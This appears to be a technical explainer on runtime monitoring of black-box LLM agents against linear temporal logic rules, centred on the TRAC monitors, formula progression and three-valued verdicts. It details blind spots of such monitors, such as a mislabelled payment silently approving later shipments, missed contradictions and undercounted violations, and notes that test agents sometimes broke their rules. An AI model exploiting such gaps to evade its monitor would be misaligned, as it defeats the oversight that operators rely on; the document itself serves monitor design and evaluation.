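# Runtime monitoring of black-box LLM agents against rules written in linear temporal logic

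## What is being checked, and against what kind of rule?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as sending an email or calling a payment service, reads the result, and chooses again. In runtime monitoring, a separate program checks the agent's behaviour against written rules while the agent runs. Many of these rules concern the order of events, for example that payment must come before shipment, that a human must approve a large transfer before it is made, or that an invoice must eventually be followed by a payment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing such rules. Computer scientists have used it for decades to state how software and hardware should behave over time, and several research groups now apply it to LLM agents.

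One of these groups, at the University of Toronto, describes a family of monitors called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026). The monitors check an agent from outside against rules written in LTL. Most of the definitions that follow are the Toronto group's.

### An agent seen from outside

A black-box agent is an agent whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, while its weights, code and internal states stay hidden. In symbols, let I be the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. At each step t the agent M receives an input iₜ and produces the output

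oₜ = M(i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …, iₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, iₜ)

so an output may depend on the whole history and not only on the latest input. The set I also contains an empty input, for steps at which the agent carries on without receiving anything new. If a chatbot answers one prompt with five sentences, an observer can treat the answer as five steps, with a real input at the first and an empty one at the other four.

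The definition doesn't specify how M works, so it can be applied to a model its users cannot inspect. Many companies build products on such models, which belong to somebody else. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes decision support for military staffs, where models are procured components and the vendor decides when to update them, so retraining is not an option. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) concludes more generally that nobody can verify an LLM's internal reasoning before deployment, but a monitor can still enforce constraints on its observable behaviour. Such a monitor cannot detect misbehaviour that never appears in an input or an output.

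A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, where each step is an input and the output that followed. Whoever sets up the monitor decides what counts as one step, which might be a sentence or an action. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give each action of the agent one position in the trace and attach a tool's reply to the record of the call, so the reply has no position of its own. This changes the meaning of any rule that contains "next", because the next position after a tool call is the agent's next action rather than the tool's reply.

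Rules refer to propositions, which are more definite than raw text. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at a step, such as "the agent pays for the order". A labeller is the program or model that reads the trace so far and lists the propositions that are true at the current step. Formally, it is a function L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P, which takes any non-empty sequence of input-output pairs and returns a subset of P, the set of all propositions in use.

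As a running example, take an agent that buys goods for a company. It receives invoices, pays suppliers, books the shipment of the goods and moves money between accounts. Here is a short trace with its labels:

| Step | Input | Output | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier's invoice for $4,000 | The agent files the invoice | invoice |
| 2 | (empty) | The agent books the shipment | ship |
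| 3 | (empty) | The agent pays the $4,000 | pay |
| 4 | A request to move $25,000 to another company account | The agent asks a manager | (none) |
| 5 | "Yes, go ahead" | The agent moves the $25,000 | approve, large |

The manager's words at step 5 count as an approval only when read with step 4, so the labeller gets the history as well as the latest pair. Labellers make mistakes that carry over into the monitor's results, but for now we assume that the labels are right.

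Runtime monitoring checks a trace during the run, while there is still time to stop the agent, and auditing checks the log afterwards. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call these online and offline monitoring in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the same program can do both, because an auditor can simply run the monitor on the first step of the log, then on the first two steps, and so on to the end. Unlike an offline monitor, an online monitor must use little time and memory, because it is part of the running system.

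### Why one action at a time is not enough

The agent in the table goes wrong at step 2, where it books the shipment before paying. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the run would be in order, although it would contain exactly the same actions. A filter that judges each action by itself must give the same answer about the booking in both runs, so it will be wrong about one of them. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar case, a refund policy that caps the amount and also requires prior approval. The amount can be checked from the current call, but checking for approval requires looking at the earlier actions.

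A programmer would enforce this rule by setting a "paid" flag when the payment goes through and checking it before any shipment. That is already a monitor with one bit of memory, and it works well for a single rule. With two or three dozen rules, some about the next step and some about events any distance apart, hand-written flags become hard to get right and harder for anyone else to check. With a temporal logic, the rule's author writes only the rule, and a general algorithm keeps track of what has happened so far.

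A monitor can check some rules without remembering what happened earlier. For example, one of the rules that Alamdari and colleagues gave to agents in a cooking game was "Do not drop things", which a monitor can check by looking at each action on its own.

### The syntax and meaning of LTL

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence σ = σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, …, in which each σᵢ is the set of propositions that are true at step i. The following grammar generates all the formulas:

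φ ::= p | ⊤ | ⊥ | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ○φ | φ U φ

Here p is any proposition, ⊤ and ⊥ are the constants true and false, and ¬, ∨ and ∧ are "not", "or" and "and" from ordinary logic. The arrow in a → b ("a implies b") abbreviates ¬a ∨ b. Only the operators ○ (next) and U (until) deal with time, and they yield two more as abbreviations:

- ○φ, "next φ", is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
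- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates ⊤ U φ. It is true at step i if φ is true at i or at some later step.
- □φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬◇¬φ. It is true at step i if φ is true at i and at every later step.

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. "Always stop at red lights", an example from the Toronto paper, becomes □(red_light → stop).

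"Eventually" includes the present, so ◇pay is true at a step in which the agent pays. To say that B comes strictly after A, one therefore has to write ◇(A ∧ ○◇B); without the ○, a single step with both A and B would satisfy the formula. In φ U ψ, φ may already be false at the step where ψ becomes true.

### Three rules for the purchasing agent

The company in the example has three rules, all close to examples that Alamdari and colleagues use.

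**R1. No shipment before payment:** (¬ship U pay) ∨ □¬ship

The rule "no shipment until payment" needs both halves of the formula. The left half, ¬ship U pay, requires payment to happen at some step. Suppose the supplier runs out of stock and the order lapses, so the agent never pays and never ships. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the run violates ¬ship U pay. The right half, □¬ship, allows this run. Logicians call the combination "weak until".

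Informal English often leaves unclear whether the event after "until" has to happen. One test pattern in the Toronto paper is described informally as, roughly, "after a square, no fox should appear until a circle does." Its formula uses the plain until, so the more exact wording beside it adds that a circle must appear at some point after every square. Few people would read that requirement into the informal sentence.

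One can also state R1 in terms of the past, using the operators of past-time LTL: whenever the agent ships, it has paid at that step or earlier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system named TemporalGuard that treats a conversation with an LLM as a trace and checks it against past-time rules.

**R2. Every invoice is eventually paid:** □(invoice → ◇pay)

The formula requires that whenever an invoice arrives, a payment follows at that step or later. It sets no deadline, so an agent that pays after several months still complies.

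**R3. No large transfer before a human approves:** (¬large U approve) ∨ □¬large

This has the same shape as R1, with a large transfer in place of the shipment and an approval in place of the payment.

The trace in the table breaks R1 at step 2. It satisfies R2, since the payment at step 3 answers the invoice of step 1. It also satisfies R3, although the approval and the transfer fall in the same step, because the "until" operator permits that. This is harmless here because the input comes first within a step, so the manager did approve before the money moved. But if the agent had booked the shipment and made the payment within one output, the labels would be "ship, pay" and R1 would hold whichever of the two came first. Cutting the trace into finer steps fixes this.

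The formulas are also less precise than the sentences beside them. In R2, a single payment satisfies the rule for every invoice open at the time, since "pay" does not specify which invoice the agent paid. R1 restricts nothing after the first payment, and R3 restricts nothing after the first approval, so one "Yes, go ahead" would permit every large transfer for the rest of the run. A company that wants an approval for each transfer needs separate propositions for each transfer, or a stricter formula.

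### Safety rules and liveness rules

Once the agent has booked the shipment at step 2, nothing it does later can undo the violation of R1. A rule is a safety rule if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Such a beginning is usually called a bad prefix, a term Bauer and colleagues take from Kupferman and Vardi. R1 and R3 are safety rules, so a monitor can report a violation of either one at the exact step where it becomes final.

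R2 is a liveness rule, which means that no finite run can break it. However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the payment may still come at the next step. A monitor that reports only definite violations will therefore never report one for R2 during the run, and at most steps its verdict will be "undecided so far". Xiao and colleagues use a variant of LTL for finite traces, in which an unanswered trigger counts as a pending duty while the session is open but as a failure once it closes.

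The formula ¬ship U pay, which uses the plain until, is equivalent to R1 ∧ ◇pay, where R1 is a safety rule and ◇pay is a liveness rule. A monitor can detect a shipment made before payment, but it can't detect that payment will never arrive.

Adding a deadline turns a duty like R2 into a safety rule. "Pay within two steps of the invoice" becomes □(invoice → (pay ∨ ○pay ∨ ○○pay)). A finite run can violate this rule, because two steps after the invoice we know whether payment was made on time. Most companies have payment terms, so the version with a deadline is closer to what they mean as well as easier to monitor.

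### Where the method comes from

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic to the study of programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). He observed that the classical approach treated a program as something with a beginning, an end and a result, whereas an operating system is not supposed to halt. This is why the logic uses infinite sequences. He reduced program correctness to two main concepts. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality means that one situation is guaranteed to lead to another. His example of eventuality was an operating system that grants every incoming request. R2 has the same form, with an invoice in place of the request. Pnueli limited the paper to these two concepts, but he also mentioned a useful property outside them, that if user A asks for a resource before user B does, B must not receive it before A. R1 and R3 resemble this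 last example because they also constrain which of two events has to come first. A few years later, Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, presented temporal logic more generally as a tool for reasoning about sequences of states.

Pnueli wanted to prove that a program is correct in all its executions. Model checking, a later technique with the same aim, automatically examines every possible execution, which requires a precise model of the system. Runtime verification checks only whether a single execution, in progress or recorded, satisfies the formula. The result does not cover other executions, but Bauer and colleagues note that the method works on black-box systems for which no model exists. An LLM agent is such a system.

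Companies have also long checked their own procedures in this way, to see whether orders, invoices and approvals pass through the prescribed stages. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith's *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, an earlier workshop version of the Toronto study, presents its methods as an adaptation of formal techniques from such process monitoring. Agents add a new difficulty because they produce free text, which must be interpreted to obtain propositions, whereas a traditional monitor reads them directly from a database or a program variable.

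It is still uncommon to check LLM agents against temporal-logic rules at run time. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 and classified 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. Of the 38, 13 use LTL or a related temporal logic as their formal basis, and 8 check at run time. Only three studies in their table do both: Agent-C, LogicGuard and Safe Tool Use. Of the other ten that use temporal logic, five translate ordinary language into formulas and five check a plan or a model of the agent before anything runs.

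These counts show proportions in an incomplete sample. When three of the survey's authors repeated the search in September, they agreed on eleven eligible records missing from the collection, ten of which predate the original search. The Toronto work is also missing from the table, and the monitor by Xiao and colleagues appeared after the search closed.

### The three test environments

Alamdari and colleagues tested their monitors on LLM agents in three simulated environments. In each, they gave the agents a task and told them to obey a list of rules. The agents sometimes broke the rules anyway, and the monitors had to detect these violations.

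IPC-Trucks is a logistics problem from the Fifth International Planning Competition. In the version used for the auditing tests, one truck with four loading areas has to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules. One rule is that package 2 should be delivered before package 1. One can write this in LTL using the same form as R1: (¬deliver1 U deliver2) ∨ □¬deliver1.

TextWorld is a text-based game in which the agent prepares a meal. One rule requires the agent to examine an item in the step after taking it, which can be written as □(take → ○examine), with one such formula for each item. Another forbids taking the knife unless the agent uses it to chop, slice or dice something within four steps.

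In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out simple school experiments by typing commands, in this case a measurement with a thermometer. One of its five rules requires the agent to measure the temperature of a substance before putting the substance into a box. This rule has the same form as R1, with the measurement in place of the payment and the box in place of the shipment.

The rules are not equally strong as evidence, because the logistics domain already contained ordering preferences of this kind, written by people with no stake in TRAC, while the Toronto group devised the rules for the other two environments itself. The paper's introduction motivates the approach with a duty like R2, which requires that a valid invoice eventually be paid. But every rule on the three auditing lists is a safety rule, meaning that something never happens, happens only after something else, or happens within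 a fixed number of steps. The agents in these environments therefore test rules like R1 and R3 many times but never test open-ended duties like R2.

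## How does a monitor reach a verdict on a run that has not ended?

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence, but a monitor only ever has a finite number of steps to go on. Bauer and colleagues therefore give a formula three possible values on a finite trace. In their semantics, which they call LTL₃, the value of a formula φ on a trace u is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
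- violated, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- undecided so far, in every other case.

A verdict is final only if it holds for every possible continuation of the run, so later steps cannot overturn it. The trace so far is a bad prefix, in the sense of the previous section, if every continuation violates φ, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. Alamdari and colleagues apply this definition unchanged to the sets of propositions that the labeller produces.

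A monitor needs more than two verdicts for a rule such as ¬ship U pay. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has initialised its global objects, a rule of the same form. Once initialisation finishes without a thread having started, the rule holds whatever happens next, and the monitor can stop. Before then, the rule has not been broken but still could be. A monitor that can only answer "true" or "false" must either give both situations the same verdict or report a violation before one has occurred.

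The definition counts every logically possible continuation, including ones the agent would never produce. Suppose the purchasing agent writes that its next step will be to book an unpaid shipment. R1 is still undecided, because in some continuation the agent pays first. The monitor would need a model of the agent to rule that continuation out, and there isn't one for a black-box agent.

### Rewriting the rule after each step

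No program can go through infinitely many continuations one at a time. TRAC uses progression instead, a technique that rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. An LTL formula places some demand on the current step and some demand on the steps after it. Progression checks the current demand against the labels and keeps the other, which is the residual formula. Write prg(φ, S) for the result of progressing φ when S is the set of propositions that are true at this step. Each operator has its own rule:

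| Formula | Result of progression with S |
|---|---|
| p | ⊤ if p is in S, otherwise ⊥ |
| ⊤ or ⊥ | the same constant |
| ¬φ | ¬prg(φ, S) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prg(φ, S) ∧ prg(ψ, S) |
| φ ∨ ψ | prg(φ, S) ∨ prg(ψ, S) |
| ○φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | prg(ψ, S) ∨ (prg(φ, S) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| ◇φ | prg(φ, S) ∨ ◇φ |
| □φ | prg(φ, S) ∧ □φ |

The rule for ○ removes the operator, because the next step is about to become the current one. The rule for U says that an "until" formula holds if either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and the whole formula holds from the next step. The program must also simplify the result, replacing ⊤ ∧ φ with φ, ⊥ ∧ φ with ⊥ and so on, because it can give a final verdict only when the formula is ⊤ or ⊥.

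Under these rules, a sequence satisfies φ from step t onwards exactly when it satisfies prg(φ, Sₜ) from step t + 1 onwards. Bacchus and Kabanza proved this in 2000 in work on automated planning.

Take R1, which is (¬ship U pay) ∨ □¬ship, and a first step at which only "invoice" is true. The two halves progress as follows:

prg(¬ship U pay, {invoice}) = ⊥ ∨ (⊤ ∧ (¬ship U pay)) = ¬ship U pay

prg(□¬ship, {invoice}) = ⊤ ∧ □¬ship = □¬ship

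The invoice does not change R1. The table continues from that point with two traces. In trace A the agent ships without paying, and in trace B it pays before shipping.

| Trace | Step | True propositions | Residual formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | invoice | R1 | undecided so far |
| A | 2 | ship | ⊥ | violated |
| B | 1 | invoice | R1 | undecided so far |
| B | 2 | pay | ⊤ | satisfied |
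| B | 3 | ship | ⊤ | satisfied |

At step 2 of trace A, the shipment turns both halves of the formula into ⊥. At step 2 of trace B, the payment turns the left half into ⊤, which is enough to make an "or" true.

### The TRAC loop

TRAC starts with the rule as its formula ψ₀ and with an empty record called the witness. At each step t it does the following:

1. It passes the input iₜ to the agent and receives the output oₜ.
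2. It sets the verdict to "undecided so far".
3. It calls the labeller on the whole history and receives the set S.
4. It computes the new residual formula, ψₜ = prg(ψₜ₋₁, S).
5. If ψₜ differs from ψₜ₋₁, it adds an entry to the witness with the step number, the input, the output, the set S and the formula ψₜ.
6. If ψₜ is ⊥ it changes the verdict to "violated", and if ψₜ is ⊤ to "satisfied".
7. It reports the verdict and the witness, and moves on to the next step.

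The witness explains the verdict. In trace A it has one entry, for step 2, which contains the shipment booking, the label "ship" and the formula ⊥. It would still have one entry if 500 uneventful steps had come before the shipment, so a reviewer can go straight to the shipment. But a violation of R1 also depends on the absence of a payment, and steps without consequences leave no entry. If the labeller missed a payment at step 312, the witness would not include that step, so a reviewer who doubts the verdict has to check the full log.

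A monitor with several rules can run the loop on each rule separately or on one long formula that joins them with "and". Alamdari and colleagues allow both but argue for keeping the rules separate, so that a report can show which rule the agent broke.

### What a verdict guarantees

TRAC's final verdicts are always right provided that its labeller is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a false proposition or omits a relevant true one. The soundness theorem of Alamdari and colleagues covers any LTL formula ψ and any finite history. If TRAC returns "violated", no extension of the history can satisfy ψ, and if it returns "satisfied", no extension can violate ψ. The proof uses the equivalence above. Each progression step preserves truth, so after t steps the complete run satisfies ψ exactly when the remainder of the run satisfies ψₜ. TRAC returns "violated" when ψₜ is ⊥, which no remainder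 satisfies, and "satisfied" when ψₜ is ⊤, which every remainder satisfies.

The guarantee holds only if the labeller is perfect. If the labeller misses the payment in trace B, TRAC reports a false violation at step 3, and someone will probably investigate and find the error. If the labeller instead reports a payment that never happened, R1 becomes ⊤. Since ⊤ always progresses to ⊤, TRAC then approves every shipment for the rest of the run, which gives nobody a reason to look for the error.

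The theorem also works in one direction only. In some cases the LTL₃ verdict is already "violated" or "satisfied" while TRAC still returns "undecided so far". The reason is that TRAC looks for the constant ⊥, and a formula can be contradictory without being ⊥. Suppose the company adds two more rules:

- □(pay → ◇ship): once the agent has paid for goods, it must eventually ship them.
- □(recall → □¬ship): after a recall notice, the agent must not ship anything again.

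The agent pays at step 1, and a recall notice arrives at step 2. If TRAC monitors the two rules as one formula, the residual formula is now

◇ship ∧ □¬ship

together with the two original rules. No continuation can satisfy this, so under LTL₃ the run has already violated the combined formula. But neither part is ⊥, and progression copies both unchanged at every step without a shipment. If the agent obeys the recall, TRAC will report "undecided so far" for ever. Monitoring the rules separately doesn't help, because each of them on its own really is undecided.

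The monitor detects other contradictions only after a delay. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) discusses the formula □(p ∨ (○q ∧ ○¬q)). The part in the inner brackets can never be true, so the formula means the same as □p. After a step without p, progression leaves q ∧ ¬q, together with the original formula. Unless the program simplifies this pattern to false, it detects the violation only at the next step, when either q or ¬q turns out false. A one-step delay may not matter to an auditor, but it does if the monitor is supposed to stop the agent.

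Alamdari and colleagues mention the incompleteness in an appendix and cite Bauer and Falcone, who consider such cases mainly theoretical and rare in real specifications. This is plausible for a single, carefully written rule. The recall example could arise more easily, because it only requires two departments' rules to conflict in a situation neither anticipated. A monitor could test after each step whether any continuation still satisfies the residual formula. That problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL, so every known method can take exponential time on the hardest formulas, and Bauer and colleagues reject a check of the same complexity because it takes too much computation during a run. For a few short rules, it may still be fast enough.

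### Starting again after a verdict

In the basic algorithm, monitoring of a rule stops once its verdict is final. If the agent in trace A books a second unpaid shipment, TRAC can't count it, because the formula is already ⊥. The variant TRAC-R adds a reset at the end of the loop, which restores the original formula and empties the witness after a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied". Alamdari and colleagues add the reset because a company may want to know how often an agent breaks a rule, and because one wrong label should not settle a rule for good when labels are noisy.

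On a rule like R1, whether the reset works depends on how the labeller treats the payment. "Pay" can be a momentary event, true only at the step where the money moves. It can also be a lasting fact, "paid", which stays true afterwards. Here is trace B again under TRAC-R, with R1 written once with "pay" and once with "paid":

| Step | Labels, momentary event | Verdict | Labels, lasting fact | Verdict |
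|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice | undecided so far | invoice | undecided so far |
| 2 | pay | satisfied, then reset | paid | satisfied, then reset |
| 3 | ship | violated, then reset | paid, ship | satisfied, then reset |

With the momentary label, TRAC-R flags a shipment that complies with the rule, because the reset after step 2 restores R1 in full and the monitor finds a shipment at step 3 with no payment since the reset. With the lasting label, the payment proposition is still true at step 3, so the verdict is correct.

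A lasting "paid" label can also miss violations, because once it is true, TRAC-R returns "satisfied" at every step, even if a second order ships without payment. The labeller would have to withdraw "paid" when a new order begins, so that the proposition means "the current order is paid". The label for the restricted act, "ship", has to be true only at the step where the shipment happens. If the labeller turned it into a lasting "shipped", TRAC-R would report the same premature shipment at every step until the payment arrived.

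This affects only rules that can end in "satisfied", such as R1 and R3. In the study's environments, the delivery orders in IPC-Trucks should be unaffected if the labels come from the simulation's state, where a delivered package stays delivered. The ScienceWorld rule about measuring a substance before boxing it is more likely to be affected, because measuring is an act rather than a lasting state. The choice of labels also matters for the experiments, since the study uses TRAC-R with perfect labels as its ground truth.

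### Rules that stay undecided for ever

Rules differ in which final verdicts a finite run can produce:

| Rule | Can a finite run satisfy it for good? | Can a finite run violate it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| ◇pay | yes, with the first payment | no |
| □¬drop ("Do not drop things") | no | yes |
| R1, no shipment before payment | yes | yes |
| R2, every invoice is eventually paid | no | no |

At the end of a run, "undecided so far" is the best possible result for □¬drop and the only possible result for R2. As the previous section explained, no finite run can violate R2, because the payment may still come. No finite run can permanently satisfy it either, because another invoice may arrive and never be paid.

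Alamdari and colleagues use a duty of this kind to introduce their method, but their algorithm will never give a final verdict on it. Auditing the log afterwards doesn't change this, because the auditor runs the same monitor.

Bauer and colleagues call a trace ugly if no continuation of it is a good or a bad prefix, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. For R2 every finite trace is ugly, including the empty one. Such formulas are common. Bauer and colleagues tried to build a three-valued monitor for each of the 97 usable LTL formulas in a well-known collection of specifications from real projects, from which Dwyer and colleagues had derived standard patterns. For nearly half of the formulas, 43 in one part of the paper and 44 in another, the monitor had a single state and always output "undecided".

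### Deadlines, closed logs and provisional verdicts

The previous section added a deadline to R2, "pay within two steps of the invoice". Call this version R2′:

□(invoice → (pay ∨ ○pay ∨ ○○pay))

Progression turns the deadline into a countdown. In the following trace the agent never pays, and a second invoice arrives at step 3.

| Step | True propositions | Residual formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
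| 1 | invoice | (pay ∨ ○pay) ∧ R2′ | undecided so far |
| 2 | (none) | pay ∧ R2′ | undecided so far |
| 3 | invoice | ⊥ | violated |

TRAC-R correctly reports the violation at step 3, but its reset causes another error. When the formula collapses to ⊥, the duty to pay the second invoice by step 5 is lost, and the reset restores only the general rule. If the agent doesn't pay the second invoice either, TRAC-R won't report it. TRAC-R can therefore undercount violations whenever a new duty begins before an old one has expired.

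A deadline in steps also doesn't limit how much time passes. Bauer and colleagues point out that people who write "○○○a", where each ○ means "next", usually mean three units of time, however many events occur in between. With an LLM agent the mismatch can be large, because a step may be a sentence or an action, and two steps can take a second or, if a manager has to answer, a week. An agent that has stopped working takes no steps, so its deadline never expires. Long deadlines are also clumsy to write, because a limit of 200 steps needs 200 nested "next" operators.

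The second half of the paper by Bauer and colleagues develops a timed logic, TLTL, in which every event carries a time stamp and a rule can restrict the time since an event last happened or until it happens again. *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, handles real time within a rewriting monitor. In their framework, EAGLE, rules can refer to a clock variable, and a rule with a time limit becomes false at the first event whose clock reading is past the limit. An event still has to arrive, so a company that wants to detect an overdue payment by a stalled agent has to use a timer to send the monitor an empty step.

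Once a log is closed, a monitor can ignore infinite continuations. It can use LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, which has the same operators but assumes that the trace has a last step. "Eventually" then means at some step up to the last, and "always" means at every such step. Barringer and colleagues show that a monitor that works by rewriting needs little change to handle this. Their example, □(x > 0 → ◇(y > 0)), has the form of R2. The monitor rewrites the formula as usual while events come in. At the end of the trace, it counts every pending "eventually" as false and every "always" as true. If an invoice is still open, the residual formula for R2 is ◇pay ∧ R2, which becomes ⊥ ∧ ⊤, or ⊥, so the log violates the rule. If no invoice is open, the residual formula is R2 alone, which becomes ⊤, so the log satisfies the rule.

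TRAC already computes these residual formulas, so evaluating them once when the log closes would give an auditor a verdict on the invoice rule. The same evaluation distinguishes R1 from the plain ¬ship U pay. During a run, the two always have the same LTL₃ verdict, because a payment satisfies both and an early shipment violates both. If the order lapses and the agent neither pays nor ships, both stay undecided until the log closes, when R1 evaluates to true and the plain "until" to false.

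The closing verdict depends on where the log ends. An unpaid invoice counts as a violation whether it has been open for a minute or a year. Under LTLf, even R2′ has this problem. If an invoice arrives at the last step, ○pay is false because no next step exists, so the log violates the rule even though the deadline had not passed. LTLf therefore also has a weak version of "next", which is true at the last step, and the rule's author has to choose between the two.

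LTLf does not help while the agent is still running either. If the monitor evaluated R2 at each step as if the trace ended there, the result would switch to "violated" with every new invoice and back to "satisfied" with every payment. Bauer and colleagues reject two-valued verdicts during a run as misleading. A monitor that waits until all finite continuations agree never reaches a verdict on R2, because an open invoice can always be followed by a payment, and a payment by another invoice.

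A four-valued semantics puts the fluctuating answer to use without passing it off as final. Bauer and colleagues proposed it in a separate paper of 2007 and mention it here only briefly. It keeps the two final verdicts and splits "undecided so far" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on how the formula would come out if the trace ended now. On R2 this gives:

| Step | True propositions | Residual formula | LTL₃ verdict | Four-valued verdict |
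|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice | ◇pay ∧ R2 | undecided so far | presumably violated |
| 2 | (none) | ◇pay ∧ R2 | undecided so far | presumably violated |
| 3 | pay | R2 | undecided so far | presumably satisfied |
| 4 | invoice | ◇pay ∧ R2 | undecided so far | presumably violated |

Here "presumably violated" means only that an invoice is open, which is normal in a purchasing department. The verdict is the same whether the invoice is from this morning or last year. The verdict is useful for listing open duties, much like the pending duties in the monitor by Xiao and colleagues, but it works poorly as an alarm. The monitor can flag late invoices only if the company defines when an invoice counts as late.

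### Progression compared with automata

Most runtime monitors translate the rule into an automaton before the run rather than rewriting formulas. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads the labels. The construction by Bauer and colleagues begins with two automata, one that accepts the infinite sequences satisfying φ and one that accepts those satisfying ¬φ. In each, it marks the states from which some continuation can still be accepted. The monitor runs both on the trace. When the automaton for φ can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation satisfies the rule and the verdict is "violated". When this happens to the automaton for ¬φ, the verdict is "satisfied". The construction then merges the two automata into one deterministic machine and minimises it. For R1, the resulting machine has three states, one for each verdict.

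The machine computes the LTL₃ verdict exactly, so it reports every violation at the earliest possible step. An automaton for the two recall rules together would output "violated" as soon as the notice arrived, while progression would still be undecided. Once the machine is built, each step takes very little computation because the monitor only looks up the next state.

Two stages of the construction can each increase the number of states exponentially, so a formula of length n can produce a machine with roughly 2^(2^n) states. Kupferman and Vardi proved that for some formulas no smaller deterministic machine exists. Such growth is rare in practice. For the 54 monitorable formulas in the pattern collection, Bauer and colleagues found that the number of states was about the same as the length of the formula, and nearly all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Building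 the deterministic states only when a run reaches them can also avoid the second exponential increase.

Progression needs no construction before the run, but the worst case still applies. A monitor that doesn't store the trace must record which of the 2^(2^n) situations it is in, which takes about 2^n bits in any format. On such rules, either the residual formula grows to that length or the monitor fails to deliver some verdicts. Even short formulas can grow, such as the Toronto paper's example ◇(pickup ∧ ○◇putdown), "pick something up and later put it down". After a pickup, progression gives ◇putdown ∨ ◇(pickup ∧ ○◇putdown). This is equivalent to ◇putdown, but a program that only removes constants will keep the longer version.

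Given these figures, the choice between the two methods for ordinary company rules does not depend on size. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression mainly for practical reasons. The monitor can identify which rule the agent broke. A company can add or remove a rule during operation without rebuilding anything, as long as the labeller already covers the rule's propositions. People can also read the residual formula, and Alamdari and colleagues use it in prompts that warn the agent.

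The first two reasons apply mainly to a single automaton for all the rules. They are much weaker objections to using one small automaton per rule, because separate automata can also identify the broken rule, and adding a rule means building only one more automaton of perhaps a dozen states. The readable residual formula is the more distinctive benefit. The formula ◇pay shows directly that the agent still owes a payment, whereas a state number has to be translated back first.

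### Checking the stored trace

Brunello and colleagues show that for many rules a monitor can keep the whole trace and evaluate the rule on it directly, without an automaton or a residual formula. This takes time proportional to |σ| · |φ|, the length of the trace times the length of the formula, and avoids building an automaton whose size may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The paper is theoretical, but its conclusion refers to earlier experiments by the same group in which this method substantially improved the performance of a failure-prediction system.

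The result holds for formulas that are "intentionally safe", a term from Kupferman and Vardi. A safety formula is intentionally safe if each of its bad prefixes is informative, which means that the prefix contains everything needed to show that the formula is false. A step without p is informative for □p. It isn't informative for the equivalent formula □(p ∨ (○q ∧ ○¬q)), because evaluating that formula requires a next step that the trace does not yet have. Whether a rule is intentionally safe therefore depends on how it is written as well as what it means. The paper has a matching result for rules that a good prefix settles, such as ◇pay.

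The known procedure for testing whether an arbitrary LTL formula is intentionally safe needs exponential space. Brunello and colleagues reduce this to polynomial space for formulas that consist of "always" followed by a statement purely about the past. They also prove that every formula of this form is intentionally safe on finite traces, so no test is necessary there. Every safety rule that LTL can express has an equivalent of this form, such as the past-time wording of R1 in the previous section.

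A monitor that re-reads the whole trace after every step reads 1 + 2 + … + n positions over n steps, or about 500,000 per formula symbol for a run of 1,000 steps. A computer does this in a moment. If the labeller is a language model, its 1,000 calls will almost certainly take far longer, so the speed of checking the formula is seldom a reason to choose one method over another for LLM agents.

The theorem implies a limit on TRAC's blind spot. Given correct labels, TRAC misses no violation of an intentionally safe rule and reports none late, because the labels in an informative prefix are enough to make the formula false, and progression then also ends in ⊥. R1, R3 and R2′ are all intentionally safe. The pair of recall rules isn't, because the duty to ship after paying has no deadline. If the company gives that duty a limit of two steps, TRAC still doesn't detect the conflict when the recall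 notice arrives, but it reports a violation at step 3, when the agent either ships recalled goods or misses the deadline.

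## How does a rule in ordinary language become a formula, and which rules do not fit?

Most rules for an agent start as sentences in a policy document or a contract. TRAC's soundness theorem covers only the formula, so the monitor can be sound and still check the wrong rule if the formula means something different from the sentence. Alamdari and colleagues expect users to state most rules in natural language and leave the translation into LTL to existing methods. An expert can write the formula by hand, a user can fill in a pattern from a catalogue, or an LLM can translate the sentence.

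### By hand or from a catalogue

People often make mistakes when they write LTL by hand. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), participants wrote formulas for English sentences that LTL can express, and 47%, 28% and 47% of their answers were wrong in three rounds of the study. The same participants made far fewer mistakes on other questions, such as whether a given trace satisfies a formula. Many of them misread "until" as weak until. Others assumed an "always" that the formula did not contain. Someone who assumes this might write R2 as invoice → ◇pay, which covers only an invoice that arrives at the first step.

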